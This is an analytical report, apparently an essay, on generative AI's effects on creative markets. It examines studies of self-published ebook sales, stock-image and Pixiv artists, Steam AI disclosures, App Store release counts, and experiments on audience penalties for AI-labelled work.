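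Most of the 38.3-fold growth arises because the count is a running total of sampled books released since January 2023, which starts at only about 375 books in the first quarter. If authors had kept releasing 375 books a quarter, the total would still have grown 13-fold after 13 quarters. It grew 38.3-fold because the average quarter had nearly three times as many releases as the first.

Even that is more than one would expect from Amazon's listings. Monthly ebook releases were about 120,000 in late 2022, according to the NBER, and averaged about 186,000 from 2023 to 2025, roughly 1.5 times as many. At that pace the catalogue would have grown about 20-fold. Romance grew faster than most categories, which could explain part of the difference. The sample may also contain too few books from early 2023.

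The slower growth in revenue doesn't show dilution either. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each sells 100 copies in its first quarter and half as many in each quarter after that. After 13 quarters, the catalogue is 13 times as large, but quarterly sales have only doubled because the old books have almost stopped selling. Average sales per book, counting only books that still sell at least one copy, have fallen by about 70%. This happens without AI, and with new books selling as well as they did at the start. In the real data, revenue per selling book fell by 54% over the same number of quarters.

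The small early catalogue also affects the rankings. Each week, Chakrabarty and colleagues listed the 25 highest-ranked sampled books in each genre. Early on, the sample had only 375 books in eight genres, so the average genre had fewer than 50. Science fiction had about a dozen, all of which made the "top 25". Such lists would turn over quickly as more books came out. Turnover was fastest at first, when only 28% of the listed books without AI text kept their places from one quarter to the next, compared with 62% by the end.

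Books without substantial AI text held about 88% of the top-25 places where few of the released books had such text, and about 63% where many did. This drop sounds worse for human authors than it is, because a group's share of the places normally grows with its share of the books. The result shows that AI books can compete for the top places, but human authors could hold a smaller share of those places without losing any sales.

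### Income from a book's first 90 days

The fairest test in the study compares books at the same age. Chakrabarty and colleagues added up each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale, so the growing catalogue doesn't distort the comparison. Revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight when counting only books with no AI text.

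They compare this to a college class that admits weaker students, where the class average drops but the strong students' grades don't. In the book market, sales of the stronger books fell too, so poorly selling AI books can't be the only reason average sales fell.

Average earnings for books without AI text can fall simply because a high-earning author leaves the group. Suppose five novelists each release a book, earning $5,000, $2,000, $1,000, $1,000 and $1,000, an average of $2,000. If the top earner starts using AI and everyone sells exactly as before, the average for the other four is $1,250. The average for authors who don't use AI has dropped by more than a third, even though no author earns less.

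This effect probably runs the other way. Reimers and Waldfogel found that weaker authors were more likely to take up AI, which should have raised average sales of the books written without it. That makes the fall in that average more convincing. But new authors who don't use AI also start publishing every year, and releases of human-written ebooks rose by about 19% in 2025. If these newcomers sold less than established authors, they would have pulled the average down.

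The timing fits the theory only partly. Revenue per book rose in all three bands in 2024, although about a third of new ebooks already contained AI text, and did not fall until 2025. A steady influx of AI books should have produced a steadier decline. But total releases hardly grew in 2024 and jumped by two-thirds in 2025, so revenue per book did fall in the year the extra books arrived.

If each genre were equally likely to rise or fall independently, at least seven of the eight would fall only about one time in 28. But genres share readers, a shop and an economy, so a general dip in spending on new self-published novels could lower sales in most of them at once. A few bestsellers can also swing an average. A book that brings in $100,000 in its first 90 days adds $1,000 to the average of a group of 100.

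The revenue figures only approximate authors' income. Chakrabarty and colleagues multiplied copies by the shop price, before Amazon took its share, and their records don't separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited. A novelist paid mostly by the page could have earned more or less than these figures. They describe all their comparisons as associational, not causal, but the 90-day result is still the best available sign that authors who avoid AI now earn less per book.

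### Subscriptions and the exception of fantasy

Chakrabarty and colleagues also grouped genres by how many of their titles were in Kindle Unlimited and compared the groups with the most and the fewest. In every group, books without AI text took a larger share of sales than books with substantial AI text. But that lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres with the most Kindle Unlimited titles, after adjusting for how many AI books each genre had. For revenue, it was 8.4 points smaller.

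Their explanation is that subscribers all draw on the same pool of books, so each new AI title competes for the same borrows. Price probably matters too. Someone about to pay $5 for a novel by a stranger has a reason to read the reviews, while a subscriber can try it for nothing extra and give up after ten pages. If so, authors who depend on subscription income are the most exposed to cheap competition. But the study covers only eight genres and the comparison leaves out the middle ones, so it rests on a few genres that differ in many other ways. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't claim that the subscription caused the difference.

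In fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, which they treat as one genre, revenue per book without AI text rose 35% between the 2023 and 2025 releases. This genre was the last to get AI text and got the least of it. They take the rise as a sign that a market-wide slump does not explain the falls in other genres.

The exception supports their case less than it first seems. If AI books hold down incomes, incomes in a genre with few of them should hold steady. A 35% rise needs another cause, such as a fashion for fantasy, and if fashion can raise one genre by that much, it can lower others. Science fiction also fits their case poorly. It was one of the three genres where books with substantial AI text gained top-25 places fastest, yet its revenue per book rose 4% overall. Revenue for its books without AI text did fall, so AI books may have taken revenue from them.

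### Rare phrases and the copyright cases

Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked how much the best-selling books share with other books. They calculated what fraction of each book's words belonged to phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. One such phrase, from an AI book, is "The question circled his mind like a vulture".

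| Group of books | Share of words in rare phrases found in other books |
|---|---|
| 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text | 45.0% |
| 50 top-earning books with no AI text | 37.7% |
| 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text | 41.6% |
| 200 top-earning books with no AI text | 37.2% |
| 200 winners of and nominees for literary prizes | 19.1% |

Among the AI books, a tenfold increase in revenue was associated with 7.6 points more overlap with other books. Human books showed no clear link, though the difference between the two patterns could be chance (p = 0.063). Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't show that any book was copied. Human bestsellers overlap with other books nearly as much as AI bestsellers do, and the gap between self-published genre fiction and prize-winning fiction is larger. Much of the overlap probably comes from the shared conventions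 of romance and thriller writing.

Overlap and lost sales matter partly because of copyright law. US courts decide whether unlicensed copying is "fair use" by weighing four factors, including its effect on the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta for training AI models on their books, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that any usable evidence of market dilution would have sent the market factor to a jury, in a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025). In a case against Anthropic, another judge rejected dilution as a harm that copyright law recognises, according to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*.

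The argument has now moved to a case against OpenAI in New York, where the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting the authors. According to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026), the Authors Alliance filed one against the dilution theory, and 55 other outside groups and individuals have also weighed in. The book study offers the kind of evidence that was missing in the Meta case. Its limits also matter in court, because competition from AI books is relevant only if it comes from copying the plaintiffs' work.

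### A stock-image shop that let AI in

The evidence that AI takes sales from people who don't use it is better for pictures. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. Customers pay a subscription, every image costs the same, and the artist gets 33% of the price.

In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept labelled AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Because of copyright worries, it did not allow AI images of real brands, so a search for "tennis ball" could return AI images but a search for "Starbucks" could not. Goldberg and Lam treated 1,841 search terms, covering 3.3 million images, as separate small markets. They compared changes in the ordinary terms with changes in the brand terms, which gave a rough estimate of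 what would have happened without AI.

The table gives the 2025 paper's results, converted from logarithms into percentages, and newer estimates from the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Goldberg. The 2025 paper's introduction gives smaller increases, such as 39% for sales, because it reports the logarithms as percentages without converting them.

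| Change caused by admitting AI images | 2025 paper | 2026 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists, all | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold, all | +48% | +82% |
| Images sold, made without AI | −32% | −28% |

Both versions show that buyers bought far more images overall, but fewer made without AI. Sales of non-AI images fell by more than the number for sale did, so each one was less likely to sell.

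By a rough estimate from the 2026 figures, sales per artist hardly changed among those who stayed, because the number of artists fell by 29% and total sales by 28%. But each artist uploaded about 20% more images. The 2025 figures imply that sales per artist fell by about 12%. The typical artist who stayed probably lost more than these averages show, because the artists who left tended to be weaker, and their leaving should have raised the average.

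Sales of non-AI images also became concentrated among fewer sellers. Goldberg and Lam found that an index of market concentration rose by the equivalent of a drop from about seven equal-sized sellers per search term to about five.

To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a model on images from before the change to predict from a picture whether it would sell. By this measure, the quality of new images rose by about 1% in the 2025 paper and by 10% in the 2026 estimates, presumably because they revised the measure. Non-AI images also improved a little, which fits with weaker artists leaving. The evidence on variety is weaker. The 2025 paper's introduction reports a rise of 28% to 35%, but its main table implies about 6%. The 2026 abstract reports that AI images are heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value, and that artists without AI moved into niches.

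Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how often, so they assumed that each sale happened in the month of release. When they spread sales over time instead, the growth in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%, while sales of non-AI images still fell by about the same amount, 34%. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss to artists without AI than for the gain in total sales. Artists may also have moved their work to the brand terms, where AI could not compete, which would exaggerate the fall elsewhere, but a check for such spillovers gave similar results.

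### Artists who left before the competition arrived

Uploads of non-AI images fell by about 14% in the six months after the announcement, before AI images could go on sale. That is roughly two-thirds of the eventual fall reported in the 2025 paper, so not all of the fall came from lost sales. Some artists seem to have left because of what they expected to happen, or because they disliked the decision.

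*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* found a similar reaction on two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. The study attributes this mainly to what creators inferred from each policy about their future on the platform. A platform can therefore lose human artists before AI work takes any of their customers.

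Competition alone also had an effect on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime-style art. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied what happened after the company behind NovelAI released an image generator in October 2022. Within weeks, AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of comics, because the generator struggled to draw the same character consistently from panel to panel. Kim, Jin and Lee therefore compared illustrators with comic artists, leaving out existing creators who took up AI, who were fewer than 0.5% of the total.

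Illustrators uploaded 10.1% less than they otherwise would have, and those who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions, uploaded 14.3% less. Their posts also attracted fewer bookmarks, which matters because illustrators turn attention into paying subscribers. Uploads and bookmarks both fell more for artists who mostly drew characters from series that AI users also favoured, such as *Pokémon*. A general dislike of AI doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it would have affected fans of every series. The illustrators most exposed to AI responded by drawing characters from more series. The study found a loss of audience but didn't measure income.

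### Why output can hold while income falls

Unlike the image makers, established authors have kept up their output without AI, as Reimers and Waldfogel note. But this is weak evidence that their income has held steady.

Suppose a novelist releases two books a year that earn $3,000 each. If earnings fall to $2,500 per book, her income drops from $6,000 to $5,000. She might give up, or she might write a third book and earn $7,500. Her output would then rise because her income per book fell. The stock-image artists who stayed and uploaded more for about the same sales may have responded similarly.

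Many authors also have reasons to keep writing without AI. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 mostly self-published authors, in which 48% neither used AI nor planned to. More than three-quarters of those not using it thought it unethical. People who avoid AI on principle are unlikely to switch because of one bad year, and a novel on sale in 2025 may have been started in 2023. If falling income does drive them out, the effect may take several years to show.

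Someone buying a stock image of a tennis ball will usually take any good picture and rarely cares who made it. A romance reader, though, may want the next book by an author she already follows, and an AI novel by a stranger is a poor substitute. This loyalty should protect established novelists more than beginners, who have no following yet.

The two book studies are harder to reconcile. Reimers and Waldfogel found human-written books about as widely read as before, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found them earning less. Falling prices don't seem to explain the difference, because revenue in the sales records grew faster than copies sold, so the average price per copy rose. Reimers and Waldfogel include all 30 Amazon categories, while Chakrabarty and colleagues include only self-published fiction that sells. The studies also cover different periods of a book's life. Reimers and Waldfogel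 project ratings six years ahead, so their method could miss a fall in sales that began with the novels of 2025. Self-published fiction may therefore be losing income while books as a whole hold steady, but the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Buyers can gain from AI work while makers who avoid it lose sales, as happened in the image marketplace. For every 100 images buyers licensed before AI, the 2026 estimates imply that they now license 182, with 72 made without AI and 110 made with it. Non-AI artists lost 28 sales, so about a quarter of the AI sales replaced one of theirs and the rest were new. The 2025 paper's cautious version, which spreads sales over time, gives 113 images, with 66 made without AI and 47 made with it. On those figures, nearly three-quarters of the AI sales replaced a sale by a non-AI artist. Neither book study estimates this share for novels, so neither shows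 how much of the money spent on AI books would otherwise have gone to other authors.

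## What has happened on Steam and in the app stores

Since January 2024, Valve has required anyone who submits a game to Steam to say whether it contains AI-generated content, and the answer appears on the game's store page. For ebooks, researchers have to use a detector to find AI text. Figures for phone apps don't show which apps contain AI-generated content, so the evidence about AI there comes mostly from how fast the number of new apps is growing.

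### New games that disclose AI

About half of Steam's new games now come with an AI disclosure. The share rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026, according to a Reddit user's analysis of 63,600 releases reported in CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). VGC's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use 'are up 800%' this year* (2025) reports the firm Totally Human's estimate of about 20% for the first half of 2025, and 3DM's *2026年10月Steam新作AI内容比例升至49.9%* (2026) reports 26.4% for October 2025.

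3DM complains that the Reddit analysis didn't fully describe its sample or methods. The sample, at least, looks nearly complete compared with the roughly 63,900 new games that SteamDB, an unofficial Steam database, lists from January 2024 to October 2026.

The total number of new games also jumped in the autumn of 2026. SteamDB counted 2,887 in September, 3,765 in October and 5,253 in November, and 2,790 of the November games (53%) disclosed AI use, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). Steam added more games that month than in all of 2016, when it added 4,645. The counts for a month keep rising after it ends. By December 7, SteamDB had 3,856 games for October and 5,551 for November, and 2,956 of the November games (still 53%) disclosed AI use, according to Game*Spark's *Steam、11月の新作は5,500本以上で半数超がAI使用を開示* (2026).

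The share of Steam games that disclose AI use has risen faster than people expected. Sulka Haro, who runs the game studio Mainframe Industries, checked the store pages of all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026 for fragwyz's *Three years of AI on Steam*. In July 2026, Haro extended the trend and expected these games to pass half of all releases in 2027 or 2028, but they did so in November 2026.

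### What a disclosure covers

The 1.7% is a poor starting point because developers had only just begun filling in the form. In Haro's data, the share rises from about 1% to about 7% in February 2024, when the first games submitted under the new rule reached the store. Measured from that 7%, it has grown about sevenfold, not thirtyfold.

Developers report their own use of AI, and those who expect buyers to object have a reason to keep quiet. In January 2026, Valve also changed what it asks developers to disclose. According to Tom's Hardware's *1 in 5 Steam games released in 2025 use generative AI*, the original form covered anything from art to code and sound. Output Lag explains that developers now declare what players see or hear, not the tools they use behind the scenes. If Claude writes all of a game's code and a person draws the art, the game can therefore count as made without AI.

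The rewrite also led to more disclosures. Haro checked archived store pages and found that 22% of AI-disclosing games with significant revenue had added their disclosure after release, many of them around January 2026. *Crime Scene Cleaner* added one 20 months after it came out. The share of 2024 games that disclose AI use is therefore higher when calculated today than it was at the time.

A disclosure doesn't show how much AI a game contains, either. In Totally Human's analysis, 60% of disclosures concerned visual assets such as characters and backgrounds, and others covered marketing and promotional images. A game otherwise made entirely by hand can therefore carry the label because of an AI-generated banner. *Steam新作の生成AI使用、26年10月は「約半数」が開示* (松本, 2026) also reports art as the most common use, and lists translation as another. The label isn't a sign of cheap or indie work, since it also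 appears on *Arc Raiders*, *Crimson Desert* and *NBA 2K27*, as GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* points out.

So the figures probably understate how many developers use AI, especially for code, and greatly overstate how many games AI mostly made.

*Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos* (Washenko, 2026) reports that about a fifth of the demos in June's showcase disclosed AI use, at a time when about a third of new games did. One possible reason is that developers who prepare a demo for a festival are more committed than those who simply upload a game. June's share may already be out of date, because the October showcase had 7,300 demos, up from 4,400 in June, according to VGC's *83% of Steam games released last month* (2026).

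### Whether other games increased too

By Haro's count, monthly launches of games with an AI disclosure rose from about 13 to about 530 between mid-2023 and mid-2026, while launches without one rose from about 1,030 to 1,320. On those numbers, games with a disclosure accounted for 64% of the growth, though Haro gives a range of 60% to 90% depending on the months compared.

SteamDB's yearly totals, reported by GamesRadar+, allow a longer comparison. The last column of the table estimates how many games would have come out if Steam had kept growing as it did before AI. The estimate relies on a post on the forum of Godot, a free game engine. *Is building games faster really better?* (2026) found that the yearly total grew by 1,000 to 1,800 games a year from 2019 to 2023.

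| Period | New games | Disclosing AI | Not disclosing AI | Expected from earlier growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 (12%) | 16,194 | 14,900–15,700 |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 (22%) | 16,493 | 15,900–17,500 |
| January–November 2026 | 29,554 | 12,311 (42%) | 17,243 | 15,500–17,700 |

The number of new games without an AI disclosure rose by 2% from 2024 to 2025, and the monthly average then rose by 14%, from about 1,370 to about 1,570. Based on the table, AI games seem to have mostly added to the other games rather than replaced them. Without the AI games, Steam would have about as many new games as would be expected from its earlier growth. This matches the ebooks, where the number of books without AI text held steady.

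The picture changes in the last two months, though. From January to September 2026, about 1,430 games a month came out without a disclosure, only 4% more than in 2025. There were then about 1,900 in October and 2,500 in November. Hand-made games take months or years, so developers working in the old way are unlikely to have raised their output by almost a third in one month. Autumn is a busy season, and slow approvals at Valve may have pushed some of October's games into November. I would not be surprised if

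 much of the rest came from vibe-coded games whose makers, under Valve's current definition, had nothing to declare. It would take only about one such game in every eight without a disclosure to account for the whole of the 2026 increase.

### How many new games find players

Most new games on Steam have almost no players. GaugeDB's *How many players do new Steam games get?* (2026) followed 1,471 games released between November 19 and 27, 2026. In their first week, 74.3% never had ten people playing at once, and the typical game peaked at three. Only 119 games reached 100 players at once, and 19 reached 1,000.

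The more widely quoted figure is from the market research firm Alinea Analytics, which found that 83% of releases in November did not reach ten players (1,925 of 11,127 did). But only about half of the 11,127 were games, and the rest were mostly demos and DLC, which are add-ons for existing games. Steam reports no players for DLC because people play it through the main game, so every add-on is counted as not reaching ten players. When GaugeDB includes demos, playtests, DLC and soundtracks, its figure rises to 81.8%.

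Ten players at once is also harder to reach than it sounds. If 300 people buy a game in its first week and each plays for three hours, an average of about five are playing at any moment. The game might or might not reach ten on a busy evening. Some games that never reach ten will have sold a couple of hundred copies, which is a failure for a studio with salaries to pay but perhaps not for someone who made the game at weekends.

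Neither source gives the share from before AI. GaugeDB's series starts in November 2026, and Alinea gives only the number of releases, about 1,900 in one month of 2021, according to Kaneko (2026), in *今年11月にSteamで発売されたゲーム、80％以上が「同接10人未満」であると調査報告される*. The closest available comparison is with the number of new games in 2019, which Aftermath reports as just over 8,000, or about 670 a month. If the late-November rate held for all of November 2026, about 1,430 of that month's games reached ten players, more than twice the number released in an average month of 2019. So even if every game in 2019 had reached ten players, more new games find a small audience now.

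AI may not be the cause. Steam has more users than in 2019, which makes ten players easier to reach. According to the Godot forum post, almost all the growth in 2024 and 2025 was also in what Valve calls "limited games", which Aftermath describes as games that nobody buys or reviews. This suggests that the number of new games with a real following hardly changed in the first two years of AI disclosures.

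A pre-AI share would be hard to interpret anyway. In its Steamworks documentation for developers, Valve describes a study of new games' earnings in their first two weeks. Valve considered comparing the median game of 2019 with the median of earlier years but decided this was "meaningless" because both the mix of games and the rules for getting onto Steam had changed.

Alinea concludes from its figures that most of the new games can't be taking much money from the rest, because players ignore them. It grants, though, that they are "sucking up a lot of oxygen" and making good games harder to find. Its conclusion seems right about the games nobody plays, but some AI-disclosing games do sell, and whether those take buyers from other developers depends on how much they earn.

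### What AI-disclosing games earn

Almost no games make much money, whether or not they use AI. Haro estimates that the top 1% of games take about 94% of Steam's revenue and the top ten games take about 62%. GamesRadar+'s *Behold, "the whole story of Steam's economy in one picture"* reports a lower estimate of 84.5% for the top 1%. About 28% of the games in Haro's census have no reviews, and the median game among the rest has made about $300.

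These revenue estimates are rough because Haro assumes 30 sales for every review and multiplies by the list price, ignoring discounts and Steam's 30% cut. A $10 game with one review therefore comes out at $300, so the median describes a game with a single review. The method can be used to compare large groups of games, but not to determine what any one developer earned.

Among games launched in the same month, those that disclosed AI use reached 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales, at only about 55% of the rate of the others, and this ratio has not improved in two years. GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* is therefore too favourable to the AI games when it summarises the census as showing that games with AI are just as likely to fail as those without.

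Games that disclose AI use make up 29% of new games, with 530 launches a month against 1,320 for games without a disclosure. Because they reach 100 reviews at 55% of the rate of other games, they make up about 18% of the games that get that far. Buyers gain from these more successful games to the extent that nobody would have made them without AI, and the census doesn't identify which ones those are.

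As with the ebooks, selection probably explains part of the 55% figure, because beginners may use AI more than established studios do. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* reports that a second study, of nearly 10,000 games from January to October 2025, also links AI disclosures to fewer reviews. Unlike the ebook study, which compared books by the same author, neither study compared games by the same developer.

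The ratio stayed flat while the tools got much better. This could mean that better models don't help games sell, or that they help each developer but also bring in weaker ones. Haro adds that games made with the newest tools were still in development in July.

Haro estimates, again using reviews as a proxy for copies sold, that AI-disclosing games took about 3% to 6% of sales in 2024 and 10% to 27% in late 2025 and 2026. The range is wide because it depends on a couple of hits. In a typical quarter, the two biggest AI-disclosing games brought in 45% to 79% of the group's revenue. Because the label covers games like *Arc Raiders*, these shares are weak evidence about solo developers.

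Developers of successful and unsuccessful games also use AI for different things. Haro compared the AI disclosures of 138 games that had at least 1,000 reviews to those of 400 randomly chosen games that had fewer than 50.

| What the disclosure says | At least 1,000 reviews | Fewer than 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions art, images or textures | 57% | 72% |
| Mentions voices | 24% | 8% |
| Mentions translation | 18% | 6% |
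| Is ten words or shorter | 13% | 35% |

A game with a script worth voicing and foreign customers worth translating for is usually a bigger project to begin with, so this should not be read as advice. The ten-word disclosures fit the critics' idea of low-effort work better, though a developer who used AI for one painting also has little to disclose.

### The revival of the App Store

The number of new apps released in the App Store each year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in The Information. It then grew by 30% in 2025, to nearly 600,000. Sellers (2026), citing The New York Times, reports in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* that developers released 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and about 560,000 in the first half of the year, double the total for the same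 period of 2025. This implies about 324,000 in the second quarter.

Appfigures, a rival firm, reports a similar trend with different numbers. Its yearly figures come from Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year*, and its first-quarter figure comes from MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026).

| New apps | Sensor Tower | Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 890,000 | more than 1 million |
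| Lowest year | about 420,000 (2022) | 424,000 (2023) |
| 2024 | about 460,000 | 448,000 |
| 2025 | nearly 600,000 (+30%) | 557,000 (+24%) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 235,800 (+84%) | +60% |

Both firms estimate from outside Apple, and they may differ in how they count apps that Apple soon removed or that went on sale in only a few countries. Both found that the number of new apps roughly halved, began rising in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. They could disagree about whether 2026 sets a record. At the pace of the first half, Sensor Tower's total would reach about 1.1 million, far above its 2016 figure. If Appfigures' 60% growth held for the whole year, its total would be about 890,000, still below its 2016 figure.

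Appfigures uses "submissions" interchangeably with "releases", and TechSpot (2026) describes Sensor Tower's new apps as submissions. But a submission is an app that a developer sends to Apple for approval, and Apple rejects some. Outside firms can only count apps that reach the App Store, so all these figures are best read as counts of releases. The number of submissions must be higher, by an unknown amount.

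The Information calls vibe coding the likely cause, and the dates fit. Claude Code became widely available in May 2025 and OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, in October. MacStories, a site that reviews Apple software, saw more developers asking for coverage from the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. It says experienced developers are also releasing apps more often. Appfigures cites other causes, including free publicity on TikTok and a subscription model that now pays even small developers. It also says Google Play, the Android app shop, tells "a very different story". People can vibe-code Android apps as easily as iPhone ones, so AI tools are probably not the whole explanation, unless something in Google's rules kept the new apps out.

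### Whether the new apps are any good

Demand for apps has barely grown. App Store downloads rose by 3% in 2025 and by 2% in the first half of 2026, according to TechSpot. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, compares that 2% with the doubling of new apps. Worldwide downloads rose by only 0.1% in the third quarter and in-app spending by 4.4%, according to Sensor Tower figures in 吳 (2026), *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*. Spending on generative AI apps rose by 103%, so ChatGPT and its competitors account for a good part of the increase.

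The average new app must therefore be getting fewer downloads, unless new apps are taking many from old ones. If new apps had 10% of all downloads before, they would now need nearly 20% to keep the same average. These figures show no sign of a shift that large, though they don't rule it out.

TechSpot concludes that most of the new apps look low-quality, citing complaints on social media about clones and reports of apps that leak private data or don't work as advertised. Those are real faults, but people post about the bad apps they come across and not about the ones that work, so complaints can't show what share of the new apps is bad. Low download counts don't show this either, because an app built to log one chess club's results could be a complete success with twelve downloads.

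In April 2026 MacStories reported the opposite impression. Its writers had always received plenty of poor apps, and they were surprised to find that, despite the surge, the mix of quality "hasn't suffered meaningfully". Their judgment is more useful than a download count because it is one of the few in this debate from people who know the field and look at a great many new apps. But developers who write to a review site think their app deserves a review, and someone who uploads ten clones in a weekend has no reason to contact a critic. MacStories acknowledges that it may be insulated from the worst apps.

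Like ebook ratings, Steam player counts miss good work that nobody saw. AI disclosures show how a developer made part of a game, not whether the game is fun. Release counts and the share of games that reach ten players cannot support the rank-by-rank comparison that the ebook study made. GaugeDB's launch-week peaks would allow a similar comparison, but only from late 2026 onwards, after the surge in releases had begun.

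For apps, the best evidence is still an expert's impression, which is becoming dated. MacStories was writing about the first quarter's 235,800 apps, before the second quarter's 324,000.

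## Whether audiences reject AI work or only poor work

Steam games that disclose AI use are little more than half as likely as other games to reach 100 reviews. Players may dislike AI itself, or the games may be worse, and either would produce the same gap. Some players may also feel cheated when they discover undisclosed AI. The reason matters to developers because taking more care can win over players who object to careless work, but it won't satisfy those who think image generators are theft.

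### Three reactions that look alike

People use the word "slop" both for poor work and for AI work they object to on principle. For *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026), three researchers sorted 600 Steam reviews that mention AI. They disagreed most over whether a reviewer was complaining about quality or objecting on principle, because someone who writes only "AI slop" could mean either.

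Other reviewers were clearer about what they objected to. One complained of "extra/spikey fingers" in the artwork and said that somebody should have checked it. Another loved a game but felt morally unable to recommend it because some of its decorations were AI art. A third had read a disclosure that mentioned only AI audio, found other AI content in the game, and wrote "I hate dishonesty".

Suppose players score a handmade game and an AI-made one out of ten, and researchers vary what the players know.

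| What players know | Handmade game | AI-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how it was made | 8 | 7 |
| How it was made, before they play | 8 | 6.5 |
| How it was made, but only afterwards | 8 | 5 |

In the last row, the AI game is three points behind. One point comes from lower quality, which players notice even without knowing about the AI. Half a point comes from dislike of AI, and the other 1.5 points come from anger at finding out late that AI was used.

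Researchers can measure dislike of AI by showing people the same work under different labels, and differences in quality by showing them different works without labels. Anger at learning late that a work used AI is harder to measure, because some participants have to find out late, and most of the evidence comes from individual scandals. Steam reviews correspond to the middle row, where the 1.5-point gap combines differences in quality with dislike of AI.

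### The same story with a different label

*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early set of experiments, found that telling people AI had written a short story made no meaningful difference to their ratings. The disclosure lowered ratings only for emotional poems in the first person. The same researchers then ran a much larger series of 16 experiments, with about 27,000 people, between March 2023 and June 2024. This series found a consistent penalty that averaged 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. At that rate, a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 scores about 4.7.

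In most of these experiments, everyone read a text that ChatGPT had written. The researchers told some people that an AI wrote it and others that "a participant in a prior study" did. The study's *Online Appendix* describes many attempts to shrink the penalty for the AI label, including swapping human characters for animals, aliens and robots, giving the AI a name and a face, and having people read about AI's abilities first. Sometimes one of these seemed to work, but the effect never held up in later experiments.

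The last experiment used five human-written stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition. Its 1,572 readers rated a story 0.393 points lower if they thought AI had written it, and 0.390 points lower if they thought a person had written it using AI. Since the stories were good and human-written, the label alone must have caused both drops. Readers penalised AI assistance about as heavily as full generation, which is discouraging for makers who use AI for only part of their work.

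The penalty seems to arise because people see the work as less authentic. Whenever the researchers asked about authenticity and controlled for the answers, the penalty disappeared. But the same people gave both ratings, so someone who dislikes AI may have rated the story lower on everything.

A lower rating doesn't always mean a lost sale. In one of the experiments, 864 people could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text, and the label made no difference to how many did. This is weak evidence, because the plain AI label didn't significantly lower ratings in that experiment either.

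*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI byline. The study gave 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude, with a human author's name, an AI author's name or no author line. The average score was 4.72 out of 7 with the human name and 4.52 with the AI name. With so few people, the true difference could range from a penalty of about 0.6 points to a small bonus for AI. A 6.2% penalty, about 0.3 points, falls within that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

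Readers guessed that the story took 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as human work and six minutes when it was labeled as AI work. In every group, people who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more. They may have enjoyed it because they thought someone had worked hard on it, or they may have assumed it took hard work because they enjoyed it.

Readers who felt fairly positive about AI were more willing to recommend an AI-labelled story than readers who felt fairly negative, by about 2.3 points. For the human-labelled story, the difference was about 0.8 points. An average penalty near zero for the AI label can therefore hide a large penalty among readers who feel negative about AI.

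### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people

In Todasco and Cesare's study, stories with no author line scored lowest, at 4.37 on average. The differences are too small to be sure of, but they suggest that a human name may raise a work's rating as much as an AI label lowers it. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) found this more clearly with 178 listeners. Music they thought came from soundtracks scored 3.15 for liking, compared with 2.89 for unlabelled music and 2.87 for music labelled as AI.

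Most of the experiments compare an AI label with a human one, but a Steam game without an AI disclosure has no "made by people" badge. If people mostly rate work higher for a human label, rather than lower for an AI label, the penalty for adding an AI disclosure to a store page might be smaller than 6.2%.

AI models that judge writing favor text labeled as human-written and penalize text labeled as AI-written. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose the AI-written text over the alternative 54.5% of the time when they didn't know who wrote either. They chose it 39.9% of the time when it was accurately labeled as AI-written and 65.7% when it was falsely labeled as human-written.

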